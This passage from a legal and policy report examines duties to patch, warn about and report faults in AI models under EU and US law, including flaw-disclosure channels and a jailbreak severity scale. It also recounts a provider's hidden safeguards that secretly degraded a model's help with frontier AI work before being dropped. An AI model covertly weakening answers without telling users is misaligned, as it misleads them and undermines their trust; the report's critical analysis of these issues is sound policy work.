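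| UN Regulation 156: vehicle manufacturers | No | No | No, but any update must be secure | Partly: a failed update must leave the vehicle safe |
| UK product security rules: manufacturers of connected consumer devices | Only a published contact for people who find flaws | No | No, but they must state how long updates will continue | No |
| US medical device law: manufacturers of connected devices | Yes, by monitoring for security flaws | Yes, for serious security flaws | Yes | No general duty |

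These rules mainly cover security flaws, meaning those an attacker could exploit. Other dangerous faults usually come under recall law or corrective-action rules such as Article 20 of the AI Act.

The British rules, in force since April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, require the least. A manufacturer must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, but it can choose any period, even a few months. The rules cover consumer devices, so they do not apply to a hosted model or published weights on their own.

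### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which it calls "products with digital elements". Manufacturers must look for vulnerabilities, fix them without delay and distribute the fixes securely. The law firm CMS summarises the definition of a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit.

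These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. If people can reasonably expect to use a product for more than five years, the manufacturer must support it for longer. Five years is a long time for an AI model, but a developer could not assume that users will switch to newer models, because people still download older ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

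A manufacturer may stop fixing earlier versions of its software if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without additional costs. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) counts buying new hardware as an additional cost. A developer whose new model needed a more powerful computer would therefore have to keep patching the old one. Ordinary testing and configuration do not count, according to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a guide by the security company SCHUTZWERK, so a customer might have to repeat months of vehicle tests to keep receiving patches.

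The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but the duty to patch starts only on 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt from the duty to patch unless someone substantially modifies them later. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the IT company noze, the Commission's guidance treats all installations of one software version as a single placing on the market. If weights count as software, a model first released in 2026 could therefore stay exempt permanently, even for copies downloaded in 2030.

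### Why the Act covers downloads more readily than hosted services

The Commission's guidance bases the Act's scope on where software runs. Software that runs remotely and is "merely accessed by the user" is not, for that reason alone, a product with digital elements. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application used only through a browser generally is not. The guidance is not binding, though national authorities are likely to follow it.

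A chatbot that people use only on a website therefore falls outside the Act, but the same model may be covered when people use it through the developer's own app. The Act treats a manufacturer's remote processing as part of its product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that needs an API from the same manufacturer, as most chatbot apps do.

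If another company builds an app on the developer's API, the Act usually does not cover the hosted model, because the app's manufacturer did not develop it. European Commission staff take the same view of standalone cloud services in *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025). The app's manufacturer must still consider the security risks of depending on the model.

The Act addresses a problem that hosting mostly avoids, though its approach looks backwards because the developer of a hosted model can patch it far more easily than the developer of a downloadable one. According to Recital 1, the problem is that manufacturers supply security updates insufficiently and inconsistently, leaving vulnerable products in use. Someone with an old copy of a program depends on the manufacturer to send a fix. Users of a hosted model have no copy to update, so once the host has corrected its servers, there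 is nothing to distribute or install.

The host could still neglect to look for faults or fix them. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, partly fills this gap by requiring medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage cybersecurity risks. It does not require them to support a particular model for a set period. Where a hosted service supports a product, both laws may apply. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains that the guidance did not resolve this overlap.

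An operator-owned fleet may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to products supplied on the EU market. CMS notes that software developed only for internal use is out of scope, so robots that a developer builds and runs itself are probably out of scope too. If the developer sold the same robots to a parcel company, the Act would apply to them. Road vehicles that need EU type approval, an official check of each model before sale, have separate cybersecurity rules.

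### Is a file of weights software?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that code generally means either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which programmers write and a computer compiles or interprets.

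Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. On a literal reading, then, a bare file of weights is not software. The draft does not mention weights in its passage on code, and it leaves questions about how the Act fits with the AI Act to possible later guidance.

However, developers rarely publish only the weights. A download often includes configuration files and a prompt template, and sometimes code for running the model. Some older file formats can also hold hidden code, as in some of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

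The draft also treats a printer and its drivers as one product, even if the buyer downloads the drivers later, because the printer cannot work without them. A program for running a language model likewise cannot work without weights, so if one company commercially supplies both for use together, the weights seem to be part of its product.

The Act probably excludes weights alone but covers a commercial package of weights and the software that runs them. That would be an odd place to draw the line, because a developer could reduce its duties by leaving out a few helpful files. The Commission could clarify its view in later guidance, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

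### Open-source models and the companies that build on them

Even if weights count as software, the developer of a free and open-source model may have no duties under the Act. The Act covers such software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Signs of commercial activity include charging a price, using the software as a platform to sell other services, and requiring personal data for reasons unrelated to improving the software. Receiving money to fund development does not alone make the release commercial.

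A university that published a model for research would normally be exempt. The developer in the running example is harder to classify, because it gives the weights away while selling API access to the same model. A regulator might see the free release as a way to win paying customers. The developer could reply that it earns money from hosting, not from the weights.

The release might not qualify as open source. The Commission's draft requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software, so a licence that forbids some uses would probably not qualify. An Apache 2.0 licence grants the necessary rights, but it is unclear what a model's source code would be. If it includes the training code and data, most open-weight releases leave out part of it. The weights could then count as software but not as open-source software, and a developer that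 supplied them commercially would have a manufacturer's full duties.

The Act has a lighter regime for open-source "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without supplying it commercially themselves. CMS describes their main duties as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities. They do not have to guarantee a patch and, according to noze's guide, are exempt from administrative fines.

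A foundation that maintained an open model for other companies' products could be a steward. A model-sharing site might be one too, because recital 19 lists software hosting as an example of support. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental support, but the final guidance did not exempt them.

For many open-weight models, the most useful duty falls on the companies that build them into products. Under recital 34, a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities in its whole product, including free components whose developers have no duties under the Act. If it finds a flaw in a component, it should fix it, tell the component's maintainer and, where applicable, share the fix. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the manufacturer need not tell anyone if the component no longer has a maintainer. It must still deal with the flaw in its own product.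 A company that sells robots running an abandoned model may therefore have to patch or replace weights it did not train, though adding a safeguard around them may be enough.

### Liability for a missing update

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless, but it does not order anyone to patch. It covers products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

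The directive lists software as a product, and recital 13 extends this to software used through the cloud. The directive also covers products that a company makes for its own use. It therefore applies to hosted models and company-owned fleets that may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

It is again uncertain whether bare weights are a product under the directive. Recital 13 says that information is not a product and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. In a footnote to its draft guidance, the Commission concludes that computer code itself is not a product. That seems too broad, since the directive treats software as a product and software is largely code. But a court could decide that weights, as a file of numbers, are closer to information than to a working program.

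An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. This could help someone injured by a robot whose decisions even its developer struggles to explain. Compensation covers death, injury, some property damage and loss of data not used professionally. A business could not claim under the directive for equipment it uses only for work.

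A manufacturer normally avoids liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect is due to a lack of software updates necessary for safety, provided that this is within the manufacturer's control. Suppose attackers invent a new way to mislead robots, and a model that was reasonably safe at launch becomes dangerous. The developer could not rely on the model's condition at launch if it could have supplied a patch and did not.

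The directive's definition of control includes "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, themselves or via a third party". The developer of a hosted model clearly has this ability as long as it runs the model. If a robot needs the hosted model to work, the model may also count as a component of the robot. Someone injured by the robot could then have claims against both the robot's manufacturer and the model's developer.

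A company that builds and operates its own fleet has even less room to argue, because it decides both when to release an update and when each machine may go back to work. If it sold the machines, it could still supply updates but might depend on the owners to install them. Recital 51 says that a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update when it cannot control whether the update is installed, for example because the owner ignored it. The recital adds that the directive itself does not require manufacturers to provide updates.

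The definition of control is hard to apply to published weights. The developer cannot change anyone's copy, but it can publish a corrected version, which literally counts as being able to supply an update. The most sensible reading limits control to what the developer can do. A developer that could have published a fix but did not should not be able to rely on the defence. If it published an adequate fix and a user ignored it, the missing update was beyond its control.

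This reading gives developers a reason to keep supporting their published models, but a developer might stop updates altogether to try to show that it had no control. A court should be slow to accept that argument, since the definition depends on whether a company can supply updates, not whether it wants to.

All of this applies only if the directive covers the release. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the earlier questions about source code and commercial releases matter here too. But a company that sold a robot running an exempt model would still be liable for the robot, so an injured person might still be compensated.

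Publishing a better version does not by itself show that the old one was defective. Someone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified product, but can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not modify. This defence works well for a car with a new radio but would be hard to apply to a fine-tuned model, because further training can change weights throughout the model and nobody may be able to tell which of them caused the fault.

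### When a patch becomes a new product

A developer may hesitate to patch a product if each change means repeating the pre-release checks. But if no change required new checks, a developer could get a harmless product approved and then make it dangerous. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by treating a product that has undergone a "substantial modification" as a new product, which needs a fresh assessment.

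Under recital 39, a security update that reduces risk and does not change the product's intended purpose is not a substantial modification. An update may be one if it changes the purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, or if it increases the cybersecurity risk. The amount of code changed is not decisive. Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission, in its guidance, considers whether an update creates new threats, makes new attacks possible or changes the effects of known attacks. Even a security fix can be a substantial modification if it has such effects. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially alters data flows or adds an interface that outsiders can reach.

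Retraining a model can change billions of its parameters without changing its purpose, so retraining does not automatically create a new product. But its effects are much harder to predict than those of a small correction to ordinary code. GPT-4o's flattery and Waymo's school-bus fault both came from updates that left the product's purpose unchanged. A developer therefore needs to test a retrained model broadly to know whether the risk has increased, even if the law does not require a new formal assessment.

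Vehicle law focuses more on the update process. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing software updates. The manufacturer must record which software each type of vehicle uses, protect updates from tampering and check whether an update affects anything the authorities examined when approving the vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state. The United States has not adopted the regulation, so it does not govern Waymo's updates there.

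In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes to medical devices in advance, through *predetermined change control plans*. A plan for an AI-enabled device describes the changes that the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software that detects strokes on brain scans might want to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. Its plan could specify the new data, the tests and the minimum accuracy for each group of patients. The company could then release a retrained version that met those conditions without a new application. A version that also detected tumours would fall outside the plan.

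These plans permit changes but do not require them. They also suit expected improvements better than emergencies, since nobody can write a detailed plan for a fault they have not foreseen. A separate part of US medical device law requires manufacturers of connected devices to make security patches available on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider sets out in advance and includes in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose require a new assessment. For general-purpose models, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's life. As a rough guide, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes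 the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's safeguards can take very little of it.

### Patching the misread sign

The table applies the two main EU laws to the sign fault, assuming that the developer releases the model after both have taken effect.

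| Where the model runs | Duty to patch under the Cyber Resilience Act | Liability under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | None, unless the model supports the developer's own app or device | Yes |
| In the developer's own robots | Probably none, since it does not supply the robots to others | Yes |
| In copies of the published weights | Uncertain: depends on whether the weights are software and the release is commercial | Uncertain, for similar reasons |
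| In robots that another company builds and sells | Yes, for that company | Yes, for that company, and possibly for the developer |

The Cyber Resilience Act could require a patch only if the fault were a vulnerability. An innocent board at a car park that triggers the fault is not an attack, but someone could exploit the same weakness with a misleading sign, so a manufacturer would struggle to dismiss it as a malfunction. A purely accidental fault, such as stopping too late in heavy rain, would be much less likely to come under the Act.

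Product liability does not depend on whether anyone meant to mislead the robot. An injured pedestrian would have to show that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The developer could not argue that the fault arose after release, because the fault was already in the model. It might instead argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the fault. But if a product is still within the manufacturer's control, the directive also takes account of what became discoverable after release. Now that researchers have published tests for the fault, a developer that kept running an uncorrected model would find this defence very hard to use.

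If the scene-interpreting step that Chang and colleagues proposed runs on the robot and only makes it more cautious about signs, it is probably an ordinary patch. If the robot must send camera images to a new remote service, the new data flow could make the patch a substantial modification. Retraining the model to read signs better would also need wide testing.

A company that sells robots built on the downloaded weights could install the extra step without waiting for the developer. The step loses a small share of helpful cues, so the company would need to find out which signs the updated robots ignore before sending the update to all its robots.

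## The duty to notify users and downstream developers

A patch for published weights protects only the people who install it, so someone has to tell everyone using the weights that the patch exists and why they need it. An incident report must give a public authority enough detail to investigate, but a company can file a thorough report without informing its customers. Someone who runs a robot mainly needs to know whether the fault affects that robot and how to make it safe.

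Companies that build products on published weights especially need notices because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, they inherit the model's flaws.

### Warnings after sale in American law

American courts are more willing to require a warning than a recall, partly because a warning usually costs much less. Many of them use the test in section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. Four conditions must all hold:

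1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, that the product could well injure people or damage property, and the risk is substantial.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning.

The test covers anyone in the business of selling "or otherwise distributing" products, so giving a model away does not automatically exempt a company.

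The second condition decided *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), a case about a snow blower. Ariens made the machine in 1966. John Lewis bought it second-hand in 1982 and lost four fingers in it in 1988. Studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described snow blower accidents and recommended warnings, and a trial judge awarded Lewis $410,000 because Ariens had not warned him. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 but reversed the award because it considered Lewis part of "a universe too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify.

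The court also limited the duty to substantial risks, so a manufacturer does not have to tell past customers about every safety improvement. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not have to notify all its users each time it trained a safer model.

A manufacturer that knows who has its product will find it harder to avoid a duty to warn after sale. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron had made the car and sold it to a dealer, which leased it to the track. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, Textron could easily identify the dealer as the owner, because the dealer asked for new warning stickers when the old ones wore out. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court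 for the District of New Hampshire allowed the claim to go to trial. It cited many decisions that recognise a duty to warn after sale, although some courts have declined to adopt one.

The table applies the four conditions to the misread sign, assuming that a court would treat the model as a product.

| Condition | Hosted model | Operator-owned fleet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a substantial risk | Yes, from published tests and the developer's own logs | Yes, from published tests and the robots' records | Yes for the fault, though the developer may not know who steers vehicles with the model |
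| Identifiable people who are unaware | Yes for API customers, often not for the people they serve | No outside owners to warn; the developer cannot identify passers-by | Yes for companies that have contacted the developer, no for most people who downloaded the weights |
| A warning they can receive and act on | Yes: customers can stop steering with the model | Passers-by can do little with a general warning | Partly: those who see a public notice can add a safeguard |
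| Risk that justifies the burden | Yes, since an email costs almost nothing | Correcting the robots is more useful than warning about them | Yes for a public notice, probably not for tracing every copy |

A customer who uses the hosted model to steer vehicles is much like Textron's dealer. The developer knows who the customer is, and the customer can protect people the developer cannot reach. The developer gains little by issuing a warning about its own fleet, because it can remove the danger itself. If another company owned the robots, the developer would have to warn that company.

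Most people who downloaded the weights are closer to Lewis's position, so section 10 probably does not require the developer to trace them. It may still require a public notice. In *Lewis v. Ariens Co* (2000), the Massachusetts Appeals Court suggested that a danger might be so urgent, and affect so many people, that a manufacturer would have to warn second-hand owners through the internet and the press. The court doubted that this would have helped Lewis, who bought his machine years after the studies, and wondered whether Ariens would have had to repeat the warning at intervals, and in what medium. Posting a warning on a model's download page largely solves this problem, since everyone who visits the page later can see it.

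### Notice duties in EU law

Article 35 of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to contact identifiable consumers directly about recalls and about safety warnings that leave the product in use, according to the text in Eduverse's *Recalls, remedies and penalties*. A company that collects its customers' contact details must use them for this purpose. The rule protects consumers, so it could help someone who bought a household robot built on the faulty model, but not a parcel company that bought delivery robots.

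The Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower trigger. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer must inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, when it learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. Where necessary, it must also tell them how to limit the harm. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national cybersecurity team that receives its report may warn users instead.

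A company that sells robots built on the weights would therefore have to warn its customers if someone used false signs to attack the robots. A laboratory demonstration alone would not trigger this duty. From December 2027, a manufacturer must also publish information about a vulnerability after releasing a fix, even if no one has exploited it.

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation for downstream developers, meaning companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The provider must make the documentation available to them and keep it up to date, and it must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. A provider that knows its model misreads signs should add the fault to the documentation. But updating a document does not alert a company that read it a year ago, and the article sets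 no deadline for sending a warning.

Article 53(2) exempts many open-weight models from this duty. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

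The exemption makes some sense because anyone can test a published model. But nobody can find the sign fault by looking at the weights, and a small robot company may not think to run the right test. The exemption also removes the duty to notify where the developer has the least contact with the companies using its model.

Developers often fill part of the gap voluntarily with a model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that these cards can pass on information but cannot limit use or assign responsibility. It proposes adding a safety card that covers the model's ancestry, the origins of its safety training and its safety test results. If developers of derivative models filled in the ancestry section, a company could check whether a warning about the original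 model might also apply to the version it uses.

### Reaching people who downloaded the weights

A developer has four main ways to reach people it cannot identify. The simplest is an advisory, a public statement that names the affected versions, describes the danger and explains the remedy. It collects no personal data and restricts nobody's use of the model. It can also be machine-readable, like those of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws. A company's software could compare each advisory with a list of the models the company uses. This works only if the company keeps such a list and knows which original model each derivative came from.

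Advisories are easier to match if everyone uses the same name for a flaw. In ordinary software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar system for models, called Common Flaws and Exposures. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. That figure must leave out many ordinary bugs in the software that runs models.

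Identifiers also don't reduce users' privacy, but they are hard to assign to flaws in models. A programmer can usually tell whether code contains a particular bug. But if a model misread one sign in ten before a repair and one in a hundred afterwards, someone would have to decide whether it still had the flaw. A model derived from it might also have a milder form of the same flaw.

A warning on the model's page reaches people as they choose a model, but programs can download weights without anyone opening the page. Nguyen and colleagues found that warnings about flagged models stayed on the original pages while the models spread elsewhere. The flagged sentiment classifier with 24 derivatives had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 82 web apps on Hugging Face. Five code repositories also distributed it inside containers, which are bundles of software that people can run without seeing where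 the model came from. The security database had flagged only 43 of the 419 declared derivatives of flagged models, and although some of the rest may have been safe, users could not assume so.

Sites could improve on this by having their download software display the warning whenever a program fetches the model. People would remain free to use the model, but the site would have more influence over which models they trust. A mistaken warning could drive users away from a safe model, so developers would need a way to challenge it.

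Registration at download would let a developer contact people directly, and the correction rates for consumer recalls suggest that this could help a great deal. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to share contact details before downloading a model. But the Massachusetts Appeals Court noted that registration schemes don't give manufacturers the same contact with second-hand buyers. Someone who gets a model from a repackager is in a similar position, and any licence that permits redistribution allows repackagers to offer the model without registration.

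Compulsory registration also does the most harm to privacy and openness. A list of everyone who downloaded a model could expose a company's plans or a journalist's research, and some people would avoid the model to stay off the list. People planning misuse could give false details. EU product safety law offers a gentler approach. A company that registers customers for other purposes must let them provide separate contact details for safety notices, and may not use those details for anything else. An optional mailing list on the same terms would reach fewer people than compulsory registration, but it would probably reach many of those who run the model in machines and who most want to hear about faults.

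### When a warning also informs attackers

A notice about a security flaw may teach attackers how to exploit it. The developer of a hosted model can avoid most of this danger by correcting its servers before publishing the details. A fleet operator can do so by updating every machine first. After a developer publishes corrected weights, however, many people will keep running the old ones. Attackers can learn about the flaw by reading the notice or comparing the two versions, then look for machines that still have it.

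Whether to publish a flaw depends partly on whom it endangers. False signs endanger people near the robots, and a robot's owner can act on a warning, so the case for telling owners is strong even though some attackers will also learn of the weakness. A technique for getting dangerous instructions out of a downloaded model is different, because the person who has the model may want to misuse it, and warning that person protects nobody. But publishing the technique may also add little danger, since anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

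Security researchers manage the timing through *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible and gives the company time to fix it, often about 90 days, before publishing it. The deadline keeps pressure on the company, and Longpre and colleagues cite evidence that outside disclosure makes companies release patches much faster. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act will allow manufacturers, in justified cases, to delay publishing details of a fixed vulnerability until users have had a chance to install the patch.

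Published weights complicate the timing of disclosure because some copies will never get the fix. A developer that waited for every holder to update would never publish the details. It could instead first warn the companies it knows are using the model, along with the main hosts and repackagers, and publish the full details after a fixed period. It could also immediately give the public instructions that do not reveal the attack, such as "do not steer vehicles with this version".

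### Sending one report to many developers

A flaw may affect models from several companies, as the sign fault does, and a researcher may then have to report it to each of them. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed borrowing more of the software security system for AI, including standard report forms, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a shared centre to send each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could use subscriptions. Meta, for instance, would subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3".

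This could also help warnings reach holders the developer doesn't know about. A company that built robots on an open-weight model could subscribe to that model's tag without telling the developer what it was making. An attacker could subscribe too, so the centre would have to vet subscribers or hold back sensitive details at first.

Longpre and colleagues' 2026 paper gives evidence that the current system is far from this. They compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and most did not ask for details that a developer may need to find the cause, such as how the reporter had accessed the model. They also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the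 same flaw.

Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first questions are whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, since possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, it produces a machine-readable report, which the person can download or send to selected developers, security bodies and databases.

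By default, the system keeps no copy of the report. This reduces the risk, present in any central channel, that attackers could break in and find a collection of unpatched flaws. Each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

FLARE-AI makes it much easier to inform developers, but it is too new to show whether developers will fix flaws faster. It also leaves flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work, and these are the flaws whose warnings most often fail to reach the people who need them.

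### Scoring a jailbreak

A developer that receives many reports must decide which are urgent. Anthropic proposed the jailbreak severity scale mentioned earlier on 30 June 2026, when it announced the return of Fable 5. A longer draft calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Four criteria determine a jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each of the five levels is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

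| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even expert attackers | Tools that attackers already have can do the same |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

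The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon jailbreak might well have been rated CJS-0.

The score also depends on when someone assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

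Under the discoverability criterion, publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score. This supports reporting it privately first, but it also gives a developer a reason to discourage publication even when users need to know. The developer must still decide whom to tell and when, because the scale measures only danger.

The scale suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer cannot send a fix to every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so a reviewer could raise the level of almost any jailbreak of it. But attackers who can remove the safeguards by further training may not need a jailbreak. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it could not rate the misread sign.

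### Hidden changes to a hosted model

A host can easily contact its customers, but it can also change what they receive without telling them. Someone who downloads weights can keep the same file for years and check that it hasn't changed. Users of a hosted model see only its answers, which often vary anyway, so they may not notice a change or be able to show that one occurred.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 led to a dispute over notifying users. The original system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safety, disclosed that Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier language models, including their training infrastructure. The new safeguards limiting this help would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic might alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's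 internal calculations or use a small set of extra trained weights. It expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. When other safeguards blocked a request, for example on cybersecurity, Fable 5 openly passed it to an older model.

Anthropic had given general notice of its policy of weakening some answers, but in a document that few customers would read closely, and it would not tell users when it weakened one. Anthropic said the policy was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, so the policy also protected its business.

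Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that unannounced changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had made it worse.

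Anthropic apologised and dropped the secrecy within two days of the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and had expected it to cause very few false alarms and allow a faster release.

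This is an advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. But secrecy is more harmful than the small share of traffic suggests. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. Anyone working near the restricted subjects would have had reason to doubt every answer, including those Anthropic had left alone. After a visible refusal, the same person can use another model.

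According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps now goes to the latest Claude Opus model, and the user learns which model is answering. On the main API, a flagged request fails by default and the customer's software receives a reason, though customers can choose to have an older model answer instead. Anthropic recorded the change from the earlier description in the card's changelog.

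Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and services gives consumers some protection against unannounced changes. A trader may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract states a valid reason for the change and the trader clearly informs the consumer. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the trader must normally give advance notice and let the consumer end the contract. The rule doesn't cover business customers, who have to rely mainly on their contracts.

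For the customer that tested its vehicles on one version of the hosted model, a good contract would require the host to identify which version produced each answer and to give notice before replacing it. The host should still be able to fix an urgent danger before giving notice, provided it tells the customer immediately afterwards so that the customer can stop the vehicles and retest them.

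## The duty to report incidents to authorities

Besides warning users, a developer may have to report an incident to a public authority. Most reporting laws set a deadline in hours or days. How hard a deadline is to meet depends on when it starts to run, which often depends on how much the developer can see.

### What starts the clock

The deadline for reporting an incident usually starts to run when the company becomes aware of a serious enough event and of its link to the company's product.

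The AI Act calls the event a "serious incident". Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

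A delivery robot that obeys the wrong sign but hits nobody has probably not caused a serious incident, even though its mistake reveals a fault that could lead another robot to break a cyclist's leg.

Under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, an indirect link between an AI system and a harm is enough to trigger the duty to report, according to Latham & Watkins. For example, a company would have to report a wrong medical analysis by its AI system even if the harm came only after a doctor had acted on it. The Commission had not yet issued the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in 2026.

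Under NHTSA's standing order on automated driving, a company must report a serious crash if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if another driver was clearly at fault. Because the order does not require a causal link, the company can report before anyone has worked out the cause, but NHTSA also receives many reports of crashes that the software did not contribute to.

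The three forms of deployment differ most in developers' awareness of incidents. Under the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, the reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware "of the involvement of their model in the incident". A developer could read about a robot accident in the newspaper and have no deadline until it learned that the robot was running its model.

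### The deadlines compared

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Code of practice, Measure 9.3 | Developers that have signed the safety chapter | Awareness that their model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
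| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one; the outer limit runs from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and within 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | From December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
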